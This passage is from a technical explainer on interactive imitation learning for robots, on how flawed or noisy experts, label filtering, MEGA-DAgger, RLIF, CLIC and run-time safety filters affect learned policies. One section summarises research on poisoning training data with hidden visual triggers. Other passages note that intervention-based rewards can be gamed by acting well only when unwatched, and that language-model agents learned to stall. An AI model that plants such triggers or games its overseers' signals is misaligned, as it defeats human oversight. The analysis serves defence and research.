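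Uber later made the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking available while the test system was driving, and the NTSB found that this reduced the risk. A robot in training can have the same kind of backup, such as a simple program that brakes when the lidar detects something too close, regardless of what the learner, the gate or the supervisor is doing.

With a gate that calls for help, a person doesn't have to watch the robot constantly but still has to respond correctly when called. In July, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla had filed a report with the US road-safety regulator classing a crash as a remote-operator collision. That classification alone does not show whether the operator made a mistake.

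The NTSB describes a clearer case in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was loading children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and there was no crash. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

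The car had stopped correctly and asked for help before moving, so the timing of the request was not the problem. A DAgger run would also have added the wrong answer to the training data.

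## What the robot learns when the expert is wrong

DAgger's guarantee does not protect a robot from wrong answers like this one. The bound that Ross and colleagues proved limits how far the learner's cost can exceed the expert's own cost, J(π*). Suppose a planner scrapes the wall on 10 of the 200 decisions in a trip, so J(π*) is 10. A learner that copies the planner perfectly also scrapes the wall 10 times and still satisfies the bound. A learner that steers clear on those 10 decisions has a task cost of zero, but its disagreements with the planner count as a 5 per cent error rate, which training is designed to reduce.

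Engineers sometimes knowingly choose a flawed expert because a program can supply far more labels than a person. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, a 2021 paper on simulated city driving, describes one such expert, the simulator's built-in autopilot. The autopilot has access to the exact position of everything on the road, but it follows handwritten rules and drives worse than a human expert.

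A faster expert can be worse to learn from. In *A Benchmark Comparison of Imitation Learning-based Control Policies for Autonomous Racing*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained simulated cars to copy a program that drove at one of three average speeds. The DAgger learner completed a lap in 34.3 seconds after copying the slow expert and in 25.9 seconds after copying the normal one. The fast expert took 19.7 seconds, but the learners that copied it through behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all failed to finish a lap. Only the learner trained with Expert Intervention Learning finished, in 20.4 seconds. Small copying errors probably do more harm at high speed because the car has less time to recover.

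### Noise, bias and conflicting habits

More data cures some of an expert's faults but not others. Suppose the correct command at a certain spot in the corridor is a right turn of 20 degrees per second. A person with an unsteady hand gives labels that scatter around this value with a typical error, σ, of 10 degrees per second. The same person may also have a steady bias, b, and always turn 5 degrees per second too fast. If the learner outputs the average of n labels with independent random errors, its expected squared error is

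b² + σ²/n

The table gives the square root of this, in degrees per second.

| Labels | Noise alone | Noise and bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

As the person gives more labels, the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the bias stays at 5. Noise also does little harm when the robot has only a few actions to choose from and enough labels to learn from. In the grid world of *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, the robot had five possible moves. If 30 per cent of the labels are random picks from those five, the correct move still gets 76 per cent of the labels and each wrong move gets 6 per cent.

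Averaging works only if the errors are independent. Someone who looks away for half a second gives five wrong labels in a row, so 100 labels from one drive may contain far less information than the formula assumes. A few runs may also not be enough. In *Beyond Policy Patches* (2026), a specialist policy took over a robot for the critical phase of a task, and the robot succeeded every time. When the researchers instead trained the robot's main policy on 10 of the specialist's runs, it succeeded in 18 of 30 trials. It had copied the specialist's jitter along with the useful corrections. The researchers also attribute the failures to a lack of recovery examples, so jitter was probably not the only cause.

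People's labels can be noisiest where accuracy matters most. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, measured how much people's commands varied across 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot on a hook. The commands were consistent while people picked up the knot but inconsistent when the task needed high precision. A corridor robot might have the same trouble at a narrow doorway, where a small steering error could cause a collision.

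Conflicting habits cause a different problem, because every label may be correct. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a wide corridor, and half the labels say to steer 30 degrees left of it while the other half say 30 degrees right. If the policy steers at an angle θ, its average squared loss is

½(θ − 30)² + ½(θ + 30)² = θ² + 900

The loss is smallest, at 900, when θ = 0, which steers the robot straight into the obstacle. Passing safely on either side has a loss of 1,800. More labels in the same proportions only make the policy more certain to go straight.

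*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) attributes this kind of collision to how training measures the gap between learner and expert. If training counted disagreements instead of squaring the error, steering left would disagree with half the labels and going straight with all of them, so the robot would learn to steer to one side. The paper shows that DAgger can be understood as minimising a distance that counts disagreements, but engineers often use squared error for continuous commands, as they did for the kart and the forest drone.

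Here the robot can see the obstacle clearly and can pass it on either side, whereas at the junction of two identical corridors it lacked the information that explained the planner's choice. The labelers could avoid the conflict by agreeing to always choose the left.

### Labels from places the expert does not know

Behaviour cloning uses the expert's labels only from places where the expert normally goes. DAgger also requires labels in places that a good driver never reaches, and someone who drives well along the middle of a corridor may not know how to free a robot wedged against a trolley.

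Suppose the expert's labels are wrong 1 per cent of the time near the centre line, 10 per cent off-centre and 50 per cent near a wall. In round one of the corridor example, the expert drove and the robot stayed centred, so about 20 of the 2,000 labels would be wrong. In round two, when the learner drifted into the wall, about 316 of the 1,430 labels (22 per cent) would be wrong. Nearly all the wrong labels would be about recovery, the skill DAgger is supposed to add.

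Whether an expert can give reliable corrections in unfamiliar situations depends on the kind of expert. A planner with an exact map can compute a route from beside the wall as easily as from the centre. A network trained by reinforcement learning has practised only in the situations it reached during training, so its output elsewhere may be unreliable. *PartManip* (2023) describes this problem in simulated manipulation. A learner that started with random weights quickly reached situations its expert had never met, and training on the expert's labels there could slow learning and produce a worse policy. The researchers therefore had the learner clone the expert's demonstrations before starting DAgger. DAgger's usual first round also trains the learner on expert demonstrations, but the learner may still drift into situations the expert has not met.

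An expert that can recover from a bad situation may still give poor labels there. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tests this with language-model agents on text-based household, science and online shopping tasks. The researchers let the teacher take over at the moments when the learner disagreed with it most. In every environment, the teacher finished the task more often than the learner had from the same point, so the learner had not drifted beyond what the teacher could handle. But training used the teacher's score for each small step, and those scores let the learner delay. Learners trained on them ran out of turns in a third of test runs on household and science tasks and in more than half on shopping, about twice as often as when the researchers corrected the scores.

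Robot engineers can run a similar check by stopping the learner in a difficult place and letting the expert drive from there. If the expert cannot get out, the engineers have little reason to trust its labels there. Even if the expert gets out, a robot trained on those labels may not, so the engineers have to test that robot too.

Some teams discard doubtful labels before training. *VLX-Go* (Lee, Ying and Zhao, 2026) trained a simulated robot to follow one person among several. The expert program had everyone's exact position, so it could give a label even when the robot's camera had lost the person. Software filtered these labels by how well the person was framed in the image, how close they were and how recent tracking had gone. The data for the final stage of training was one-fifth filtered labels and four-fifths ordinary demonstrations. The success rate rose from 55.8 to 58.2 per cent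 and the collision rate fell by 2 percentage points. The researchers call this a preliminary result.

### Why bad labels stay in the dataset

DAgger keeps every label it collects, which prevents the learner from forgetting but also preserves the expert's mistakes. Suppose the person in round two was distracted and labelled all 475 near-wall situations "straight ahead", when the right answer was a turn of 20 degrees per second. From then on, the person labels every situation correctly. If the robot is near the wall equally often in each round, the average label after k correct rounds is

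20k / (k + 1)

The average is 10 degrees per second after one round, 15 after three and 18 after nine. The old labels have less influence each round but stay in the dataset. As the average improves, the robot also turns away from the wall sooner, so it spends less time near it and collects fewer correct labels to outweigh the old ones.

A wrong label can last even longer if it keeps the robot away from a place. Suppose the expert mistakes an open doorway for a closed one and steers the robot away. After retraining, the robot avoids the doorway, and because DAgger collects labels only where the robot goes, the expert has no chance to correct the mistake. A wrong label that sends the robot into a wall is easier to correct, because the robot returns to the same place in the next round.

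Throwing away old rounds of data would remove old mistakes, but also the good labels that keep the policy stable. Engineers can instead record who or what supplied each label, and when. If they later learn that a supervisor was distracted for an afternoon, they can delete that afternoon's labels and retrain.

### What validation loss misses

Testing the policy on held-out labels does not reveal an expert's consistent mistake, because the labels come from the same expert. Suppose the expert always turns 5 degrees per second too fast. Using squared error, a learner that copies the expert exactly has a validation loss of 0, while one that turns correctly has a loss of 25. An engineer who keeps the policy with the lowest loss will therefore keep the one that turns too fast.

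Noise and conflicting habits raise the validation loss, but the loss doesn't show which policy is better. Random noise with a typical error of 10 adds about 100 to the loss of both learners. When the obstacle is in the middle of the corridor, every policy has a high loss, and the policy that drives into the obstacle has the lowest. A high loss can therefore be a sign that the expert is inconsistent, but engineers can't conclude from a low loss that the expert is right.

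Selecting policies by how closely they match the expert can be reasonable when the expert is good and the aim is to compare how well different networks copy it. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) describes robot air hockey players that learned from a trained teacher, with one round of DAgger-style relabelling. The researchers kept the version of each player with the lowest error against the teacher's commands, without considering how well it played. If the teacher often missed the puck, the same rule would favour players that missed it in the same way.

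To find the expert's mistakes, engineers have to measure task performance directly, for example by counting collisions when the learner drives alone. This takes many runs if the mistakes are rare. If a wrong label causes a collision on one trip in a hundred, the chance of seeing no collisions in 20 test trips is 82 per cent.

### MEGA-DAgger: learning from five bad drivers

In *MEGA-DAgger*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried to train a good policy from several bad experts. A simulated racing car had to overtake another car, and a run ended when the car succeeded or hit something. The policy was a small network that took in 108 lidar distances and returned a steering angle and a speed.

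The experts were damaged versions of a program that had won a 2022 race for one-tenth scale cars. That program divides the track into two lanes and changes lane when the other car is in its way. The researchers made each expert reverse its steering with a set probability, p, and gave each one a different random seed. The experts took turns supervising, and as in HG-DAgger, only their commands during takeovers were added to the dataset.

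If the correct steering angle is θ and the expert gives −θ with probability p, the average of its labels is (1 − 2p)θ. With p = 0.1, the learner would turn in the right direction but only 80 per cent as far as it should. With p = 0.5, the labels conflict and their average is straight ahead. With p = 1, every label points the wrong way, so the error is a steady bias.

MEGA-DAgger removes dangerous labels with a filter based on a *control barrier function*. This is a function h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of danger and negative beyond it. To stay safe, the robot must choose commands that satisfy

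h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

where γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. If h is positive now, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so h cannot fall below zero at the next step. The value of γ sets how much of its safety margin the robot may use up in one step.

For a car at (x, y) and its nearest obstacle at (x₀, y₀), the function should be

h = (x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² − α²

which is the squared distance to the obstacle minus the square of the smallest safe distance, α. Sun and colleagues set α to 0.42. The formula printed in the paper has a minus sign before the second squared distance, presumably by mistake. With the minus sign, a car two metres from the obstacle along the y axis would have h = −4.2 and count as being in danger. With a plus sign, h is 3.8.

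The safety score is the left-hand side of the condition minus the right-hand side. Suppose γ is 0.2 and the car is one metre from the obstacle. If the car moves 5 centimetres closer in one step, the score is about 0.07 and the label passes. If it moves 10 centimetres closer, the score is about −0.03 and the label fails, even though the car is still 90 centimetres away. The filter can reject a label because the car is approaching too fast, before the car reaches the minimum distance.

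When the score becomes negative, the filter ends the run and also deletes the previous 70 steps, because the mistake that led to the danger probably came earlier. Sun and colleagues tried values from 0 to 100 steps, and 70 worked best. They note that their function does not have to be a strictly valid control barrier function. A valid one would require every safe state to have a command that satisfies the condition, and a fast car close to a wall may have none. The filter is therefore a rule of thumb for discarding labels and does not guarantee safe driving.

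To test the filter by itself, the researchers trained learners from one expert at a time. For comparison, they trained others with HG-DAgger and deleted the same amount of data at random. The filter produced much better learners, though both kinds got worse as p rose. The filter removed 22 per cent of the data at p = 0.1, 34 per cent at p = 0.5 and 82 per cent at p = 1. Even at p = 1, the learner overtook in about 30 per cent of runs, because steering the wrong way sometimes took the expert safely past the other car on the opposite side.

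A second rule deals with conflicting labels. Software compares the lidar scans O and O′ from two situations using their cosine similarity,

(O · O′) / (‖O‖ ‖O′‖)

and treats the situations as the same if the result is above 0.95. It gives each label in such a group a score, which is its safety score plus the car's speed, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The label with the highest total then replaces all the others in the group. In the obstacle example, this would leave only "left" or only "right", and the average would no longer be straight ahead.

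The rule compares two scans by cosine similarity, which measures their shape but ignores their scale. If every distance in one scan is half the corresponding distance in the other, the similarity is 1, although one car is twice as close to everything. The rule also adds speed to safety, so a fast label can beat a safer one. A label that scores 0.3 for safety and 1.0 for speed beats one that scores 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for speed.

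### How the learner beat its experts

For the main experiment, Sun and colleagues created five experts with p = 0.5. The table gives average results over five trials.

| Driver | Collisions | Overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 34.0% | 65.7% |
| Expert 2 | 40.1% | 59.4% |
| Expert 3 | 29.1% | 70.6% |
| Expert 4 | 39.2% | 60.5% |
| Expert 5 | 31.7% | 68.1% |
| MEGA-DAgger learner | 21.2% | 78.1% |

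The learner did better than every expert, which it could not have done by perfectly copying any one of them. Sun and colleagues plotted the collisions on a map of the track and found that the experts tended to crash in different places. Where one expert steered badly, another had often steered correctly, and the safety score could be used to pick the better label.

If five experts each label the same situation and each is wrong half the time, independently of the others, all five will be wrong only 3 per cent of the time. A perfect rule for choosing between them would find a correct label in the other 97 per cent. The learner's improvement depends on this rule as much as on the experts. Sun and colleagues point out that the learner does not maximise their scores as a reward, but the scores do decide which labels it copies. The scores are a second source of judgement, because the engineers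 who wrote them already knew that the car should go fast and keep its distance.

The same calculation shows why the method would fail if the experts shared errors. If all five experts are wrong in the same half of situations, no rule for choosing between their labels can find a correct one there. In the blind corner example, five planners that use the same floor plan would all label the corner "full speed". Their labels would not seriously conflict, and a safety score based on known obstacles would not account for a person hidden behind the corner. If the planners' speeds differed slightly and the safety scores were equal, the rule would choose the fastest.

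In practice, experts often share errors. Human drivers may all have learned from the same instructor or be watching the same blurred video. The experts in this experiment were unusually easy to combine because each was a good driving program that the researchers had damaged at random, and about half the labels still contained the correct command. The comparison also leaves out the undamaged program, so it does not show how much of the original skill the learner recovered.

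Sun and colleagues trained each policy for 1,000 runs and tested it after every 100. Collisions and overtakes both reached their best levels after about 300 runs and then gradually worsened. They suspect that more bad labels got through as the dataset grew. Growth alone would not explain the decline, though, because if a tenth of the labels that get through in every round are bad, the share of bad labels in the dataset stays at a tenth. The share may have risen because a better learner needs the expert mainly in difficult situations, where more of the labels are bad. The network may also have fitted the bad labels more closely as training went on.

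Averaged over two tracks, MEGA-DAgger improved on HG-DAgger by about 45 per cent and on HG-DAgger with the filter by about 15 per cent. The HG-DAgger learners had only one expert, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of the conflict rule from that of having more experts. MEGA-DAgger's policy still crashed in one out of five simulated runs, which is far from safe. The researchers also put a policy on a physical one-tenth scale car, which overtook a slower car safely, but they give no collision rate for it.

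### Better and worse experts

In November 2026, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained simulated robot arms on the same tasks using expert programs from four levels of ability. The weakest programs succeeded in 42 to 58 per cent of attempts, depending on the task, and the best always succeeded. HG-DAgger was competitive when the expert was perfect, but with weaker experts it fell behind a method that also learned from the task's reward.

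The same team measured how good people's corrections were, using a trained program as the standard. On average, an action from a person's correction left the robot 3.16 times as many steps from the goal as the best available action would have. For actions in ordinary demonstrations, the figure was 1.91. In 30.1 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person stepped in. The person's action was better than the one the robot was about to take in only 52 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the participant. HG-DAgger copies all these corrections, including the ones that were no improvement.

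*RLIF* (2023) had already found a similar pattern on simulated control tasks. Its method, which learns from when the expert chooses to step in, beat DAgger and HG-DAgger on every task, and by more when the expert was worse. Its scores were up to about five times as high as theirs.

Zhao and colleagues saw the effect on real robot arms. HG-DAgger learned quickly in the first ten minutes, often faster than the methods based on reinforcement learning. But on the knot-hanging task, its success rate later dropped to 40 per cent as people gave more poor corrections. MEGA-DAgger's performance rose and fell similarly, so an early test can make a flawed expert look adequate.

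A skilled and an unskilled operator also trained robots to push a T-shaped block into place. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average to do the task and the unskilled one needed 125. After an hour, HG-DAgger's policies succeeded 63 per cent of the time on average, but the lower end of the confidence range was 40 per cent. A method that relied less on the operators' commands reached about 74 per cent, with more consistent results. With only two operators, the experiment cannot show how success depends on skill in general.

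*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation*, a review of scheduling and planning problems, suggests that the choice of expert can matter more than whether the learner gets corrections. It compares DAgger with ordinary imitation for three kinds of expert. DAgger helped substantially only when the expert knew the future, which the learner could not. The gains were marginal for experts that planned around either a single forecast or many possible futures. Yet the best policy overall came from an expert that considered 30 possible futures. A large improvement from DAgger can therefore mean that the original demonstrations were a poor match for the learner, and it does not show that the expert was the right one to copy.

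Of these tests, only the racing experiments involved a vehicle finding its way around obstacles. Poor experts could do more harm in navigation, because a car that follows a bad correction into a wall can't try again, as a robot arm often can. Few experiments have measured this harm.

### Deliberately corrupted data

The experts so far have made honest mistakes, but someone could also tamper with the training data on purpose. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) studies an attacker who can alter demonstrations but cannot control or inspect the policy that engineers later train on them. Once the policy is trained, the attacker can only observe its outputs and alter some of the images it receives. The attacker adds a hidden visual signal to the data so that the policy learns to link it with a particular action. When the signal appears later, the policy may take that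 action in the wrong place. The paper's example is a car that accelerates at a red light.

The study covers behaviour cloning and does not test DAgger. But DAgger also trains on its data by supervised learning, and it adds new data in every round, often from several people or programs. Anyone who can write to the dataset has repeated chances to tamper with it, and anything they add stays for later rounds unless someone removes it.

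Such an attack is harder to find than an ordinary mistake because every recorded action can be correct for its situation. A filter like MEGA-DAgger's, which checks for dangerous driving, would not remove these actions. Test drives would also go well unless the signal appeared. Engineers therefore have to protect the data by limiting who can change it and recording where each run came from.

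## Training methods that do not fully trust the expert

Protecting the dataset keeps attackers out, but it does not prevent an honest expert's mistakes. DAgger is vulnerable to these mistakes because it treats every label as exactly right. Other methods learn from different signals, such as the outcome of an action or the moment when a person steps in, and some check the robot's commands independently. Each method still depends on its signal or check being correct.

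### Learning from consequences

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe how imitation can fail for a learner driving near a cliff. Once the learner goes over the edge, the expert's label is always "straight ahead", because steering no longer helps, and the learner can match that label perfectly. DAgger counts all disagreements equally, so it may settle on a policy that drives off the cliff, since that policy disagrees with the expert only once, at the edge, and matches every label during the fall.

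Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), trains on costs. Let Q*(s, a) be the total cost of the rest of the trip if the robot takes action a in situation s and the expert then drives. Training looks for the policy that minimises

Σ Q*(s, π(s))

over the situations that the learners reached.

Suppose the expert would pass a trolley on the right and the learner passes it safely on the left. Both actions have a Q* of 0, so the disagreement does no harm. At the top of a stairwell, with 150 decisions left in the trip, turning away has a Q* of 0 and driving on has a Q* of 150. Suppose also that the data contain 100 trolley situations and one stairwell, and that a small network can match the expert at the trolleys or at the stairwell, but not both. DAgger will match the expert at the trolleys, because that leaves one disagreement instead of 100. AggreVaTe will match the expert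 at the stairwell, because that is the only place where disagreeing raises Q*.

To collect an example, the learner drives until a randomly chosen moment, the robot tries an action, and the expert finishes the trip. The computer adds up the cost and stores it with the situation, the time and the action. The engineers retrain on everything collected so far, as in DAgger. Each trip gives only one example, so 1,000 examples from 40-second trips take about 11 hours. The robot also has to drive into the stairwell to measure the cost of doing so, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Ross and Bagnell point out that the expert can supply the costs instead, and that even a crude estimate, such as a very high cost for going over a cliff, may improve the policy.

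With no-regret learning and enough data, the policy's cost approaches at most

J(π*) + Tε_c

where ε_c is how much more the best available policy's actions cost, on average, than the cheapest actions in the same situations. DAgger's bound charges every disagreement at u, the price of the worst possible mistake, whereas AggreVaTe's counts each mistake at its own price.

AggreVaTe scores each action as if the expert will take over straight afterwards, which can mislead a learner that drives less well. In Ross and Bagnell's example, a short road runs between two cliffs and a longer road is safe. Suppose the expert scores 100 on the short road and 150 on the long one, where lower is better. AggreVaTe then steers the learner towards the short road. If no available policy can stay on that road, the learner eventually falls off, even though some available policies could have taken the long road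 safely. A planner with more information than the learner causes the same problem at the junction of two identical corridors, where its scores favour guessing over looking first.

### Choosing among several experts

Engineers with several flawed experts can use a score to decide which one to copy in each place. *OIL* (Li, Müller and colleagues, 2018) did this for simulated cars and racing drones. Its experts were five PID controllers, simple programs that steer according to the vehicle's current error, accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Some were fast on straights but tended to crash in tight turns, while others were precise but slow.

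The method, Observational Imitation Learning, first runs each expert and the learner from the same spot for 200 or 300 decisions and scores the results. If the best expert beats the learner, the learner practises from that spot while this expert labels the situations it reaches, as in DAgger. Practice ends when the learner is about as good as the expert, or after 50 attempts. The learner then drives 60 decisions further and the comparison starts again. For the car, the score of a run was

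ζ / (0.5 Σ eₙ + 1)

where ζ is the distance covered along the lane and eₙ is the car's distance from the lane centre at decision n. Leaving the lane or hitting something cost 15,000 points.

The table gives averages over four test tracks. The best single expert was a different controller for the drone and the car.

| Driver | Drone: gates passed | Drone: two laps | Car: error from centre | Car: one lap |
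|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 100% | 131.9 s | 19.5 | 84.5 s |
| DAgger, best expert | 100% | 134.1 s | 38.6 | 88.3 s |
| DAgger, all five | 58.3% | 140.1 s | 25.9 | 87.8 s |
| Observational Imitation Learning, all five | 100% | 81.3 s | 17.6 | 74.2 s |
| Skilled human | 100% | 46.9 s | 49.0 | 70.4 s |

Copying all five experts indiscriminately ruined the performance of the drone trained with DAgger, but it made the car trained with DAgger more accurate. The car trained with Observational Imitation Learning was faster and more accurate than any of its five experts. When it was trained with only three experts, its lap time hardly changed, but its error rose to 25.8.

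The method needs a simulator that can return the vehicle to the same place six times, once for each of the five experts and once for the learner. The score also has to reflect what the engineers want. MEGA-DAgger's safety score covered only one step ahead, but scoring a whole stretch of driving can reveal that a command that seems safe now leads into a corner too fast.

*Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) puts this kind of choice on a theoretical footing by extending AggreVaTe to several experts. Let V_k(s) be the expected total reward if expert k drives from situation s. The benchmark for the learner is

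V_max(s) = max over k of V_k(s)

which is the value of whichever expert would do best from there. Suppose a corridor has a trolley and then a narrow doorway. Expert A always gets past the trolley but hits the doorway half the time, and expert B does the reverse, so each completes half its trips. Past the trolley, V_max is 1 because B could finish from there. At the trolley, A's command is therefore worth 1 and B's only 0.5. A learner that chooses commands by these values follows A and then B, and completes every trip.

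The paper's algorithm, MAMBA, provably learns a policy that can compete with the benchmark, but it must estimate the values from experience. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) criticises MAMBA for trying experts uniformly at random, which makes it slow to identify the best expert for each state. The 2023 paper's algorithm selects experts more actively and can keep improving the policy even when all the experts are poor.

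### Treating a correction as a range

The pilots who labelled the forest drone's flights got the direction right but often turned too far, and DAgger copied both the direction and the oversteering. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections), that instead turns each correction into a set of acceptable commands. The set must include the person's command, exclude the robot's, and contain at least one good command.

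If the robot's command was aʳ and the person's was aʰ, one version of the set is every command within a distance

(1 − ε) × ‖aʳ − aʰ‖

of aʰ, where the engineers choose ε between 0 and 1. As ε approaches 1, the set shrinks to the person's exact command, which is an ordinary label. Suppose ε is 0.5 and the correct rate of turn is 20 degrees per second. The robot outputs 0 and the person corrects it to 25, so everything from 12.5 to 37.5 is acceptable. Later the robot outputs 14 in the same place and the person corrects it to 22, which allows 18 to 26. Only commands from 18 to 26 satisfy both corrections.

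If the person indicates only a direction, such as "further right", the set contains nearly every command on that side of the robot's. In either version, training minimises

−log π(a ∈ A | s)

where A is the set, so the policy loses nothing by choosing one acceptable command over another.

Li and colleagues show that, in a fixed situation with one continuous range of good commands, the combined sets narrow down to good commands under three conditions. The policy must keep giving some probability to commands inside the remaining set, the person must have some chance of correcting any bad command, and every set must contain a good one. A person who always turns 5 degrees per second too fast breaks the last condition once the robot gets close to the right command. If the right command is 20, this person corrects the robot to 25. When the robot outputs 0, the set runs from 12.5 to 37.5 and includes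 20. When the robot improves to 18, the set runs from 21.5 to 28.5 and leaves 20 out.

The researchers tested CLIC on four simulated manipulation tasks, using a program that supplied either accurate or deliberately spoiled corrections. The table gives average success rates.

| Corrections | CLIC | Diffusion policy trained on exact labels | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 97.4% | 96.0% | 77.6% |
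| With random error | 93.3% | 34.0% | 17.2% |
| Direction wrong by 45 degrees | 96.0% | 39.9% | 27.5% |

HG-DAgger did worse partly because it had a simpler policy. A version of CLIC with a similarly simple policy succeeded 56.6 per cent of the time with random error, still more than three times as often as HG-DAgger. The shape of the set also has to suit the feedback. When the program gave only small steps in the right direction, the version of CLIC in the table failed completely on all four tasks, while the version that used directions succeeded 93.3 per cent of the time.

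### Treating an intervention as a penalty

CLIC still needs the person's command to be roughly right. *RLIF* needs only the person's decision to step in, because noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it. If a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, a car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment. It would do better to learn to avoid such situations.

The robot gets a reward of −1 for its last action before an intervention and 0 for every other action. Reinforcement learning uses these rewards to train a policy that people interrupt as little as possible. The penalty also counts against earlier actions, but at a discount. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action 20 decisions earlier carries a penalty of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Engineers therefore do not have to choose a fixed window of decisions to treat as bad, as they do in Expert Intervention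 Learning.

In the simulated tests, the expert had a weak policy for driving but a good, separate value function for deciding when to step in. When the value function rated the expert's command above the robot's by more than a set margin, the expert intervened 95 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it intervened 5 per cent of the time. In the table, a score of 100 equals the performance of a reference expert.

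| Task | Expert's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF with random interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | about 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| One-legged hopper | about 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |
| Rotating a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |

On the walker, nearly all of RLIF's benefit came from the timing of the interventions. RLIF was less necessary when the expert was strong. With a strong expert intervening at random 85 per cent of the time, HG-DAgger scored 113 on the walker, slightly above RLIF's 109.

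The theory explains the advantage in the same way. Let V* be the value of the best policy, V_exp the value of the expert's driving, and V_ref the value of the policy the expert uses to judge the robot. Apart from a term that both methods share, DAgger's shortfall is at most V* − V_exp, and RLIF's is at most the smaller of V* − V_exp and V* − V_ref. If the best policy is worth 100, the expert's driving 20 and the judging policy 95, the limits are 80 for DAgger and 5 for RLIF. The researchers also found that the learner performed worse as the value function used to decide interventions became less accurate.

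A real robot arm, supervised by a person, learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded every time after six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets. *RLIF* also cites a 2020 navigation system that learned to predict where a person would halt the robot and to avoid those places.

Because the robot is penalized only when the supervisor steps in, it gets a perfect score if the supervisor isn't watching. If the supervisor never steps in when the robot stops, the robot can avoid every penalty by standing still. The robot also has to try actions to improve through reinforcement learning, and the researchers leave the safety of this exploration for future work.

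Other recent work first trains the policy on corrections and then improves it with the task's own reward, as in the last two stages of *GN0*'s training. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) takes a similar approach, using recordings of an expert instead of live corrections. The learner follows the recording while it seems useful and relies on its own experience once it can do better. It earned up to 130 per cent more reward per run than a standard reinforcement learning method. These methods can surpass a poor expert only if the reward is correct.

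### When the expert changes

An expert can also give good labels at first and then change strategy. A supervisor might begin by steering the corridor robot to the left of every trolley, then decide that passing on the right is better. DAgger assumes one fixed expert and keeps the old labels, so they conflict with the new ones. A gate based on the spread of an ensemble may not detect the change, because the networks all learned to pass on the left and still agree.

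Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, address this with ConformalDAgger. The robot keeps an interval around each of its own commands that should contain the expert's command. Whenever the expert gives one, software adjusts the interval's half-width q by

q ← q + (γ/p)(err − α)

where err is 1 if the command fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, α is the share of misses the engineers will accept, γ is a step size, and p is the chance of receiving a command at that moment. When the expert gives no command, q stays the same. If α is 0.1 and γ/p is 5 degrees per second, a miss adds 4.5 to q and a hit subtracts 0.5. One miss cancels nine hits, so q settles where about one command in ten falls outside. Dividing by p makes each adjustment larger when the expert rarely gives commands. The robot asks for help when the interval grows beyond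 a threshold.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the share of misses approaches α in the long run, whatever the expert does, but they acknowledge that real deployments are finite. In a simulation where an arm carried a cup to a goal, the expert switched goals midway through training. The share of decisions with expert input rose from about 20 to about 60 per cent under ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30 per cent under EnsembleDAgger, and ConformalDAgger learned the new goal faster. When the expert did not change, the methods performed about equally. On a real arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard, ConformalDAgger triggered more requests for help after the person switched from straight strokes to zigzags, and its retrained policy zigzagged more clearly than those of EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger.

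The researchers also trained on only the latest 300 examples in simulation and the latest 6,000 on the real arm. This removed old habits from the data, but it would also remove any older examples of rare dangers.

The interval measures how well the robot can predict the expert, not whether the expert is right. It widens both when the expert finds a better route and when the expert becomes tired and careless, and in both cases the robot asks for more labels and learns the new behaviour. The calculation also needs a realistic value of p. In these experiments, the researchers set p by having the expert give unrequested input at random 20 per cent of the time. In practice, an expert is more likely to step in when the robot is wrong, so the commands the software receives may not be typical.

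### A safety filter at run time

All of these methods change what the robot learns. A safety filter instead checks each command just before it reaches the motors, whether the command came from the learner or the expert. The filter passes the command through if it is safe according to its model of the robot, and otherwise substitutes the closest safe command. Engineers can define "safe" with a control barrier function, the kind of function MEGA-DAgger used to discard labels.

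For a robot driving towards an obstacle, the filter can be as simple as a speed limit. Let d be the measured distance to the obstacle, e the largest error in that measurement, τ the delay before the brakes act and b the braking rate. The robot can stop in time if

vτ + v²/2b ≤ d − e

Suppose the delivery robot, which brakes at 1 metre per second per second, has a d of 2 metres, an e of 10 centimetres and a τ of 0.2 seconds. The limit is 1.76 metres per second, and the filter will slow the robot to that speed even if the expert is holding the joystick fully forward.

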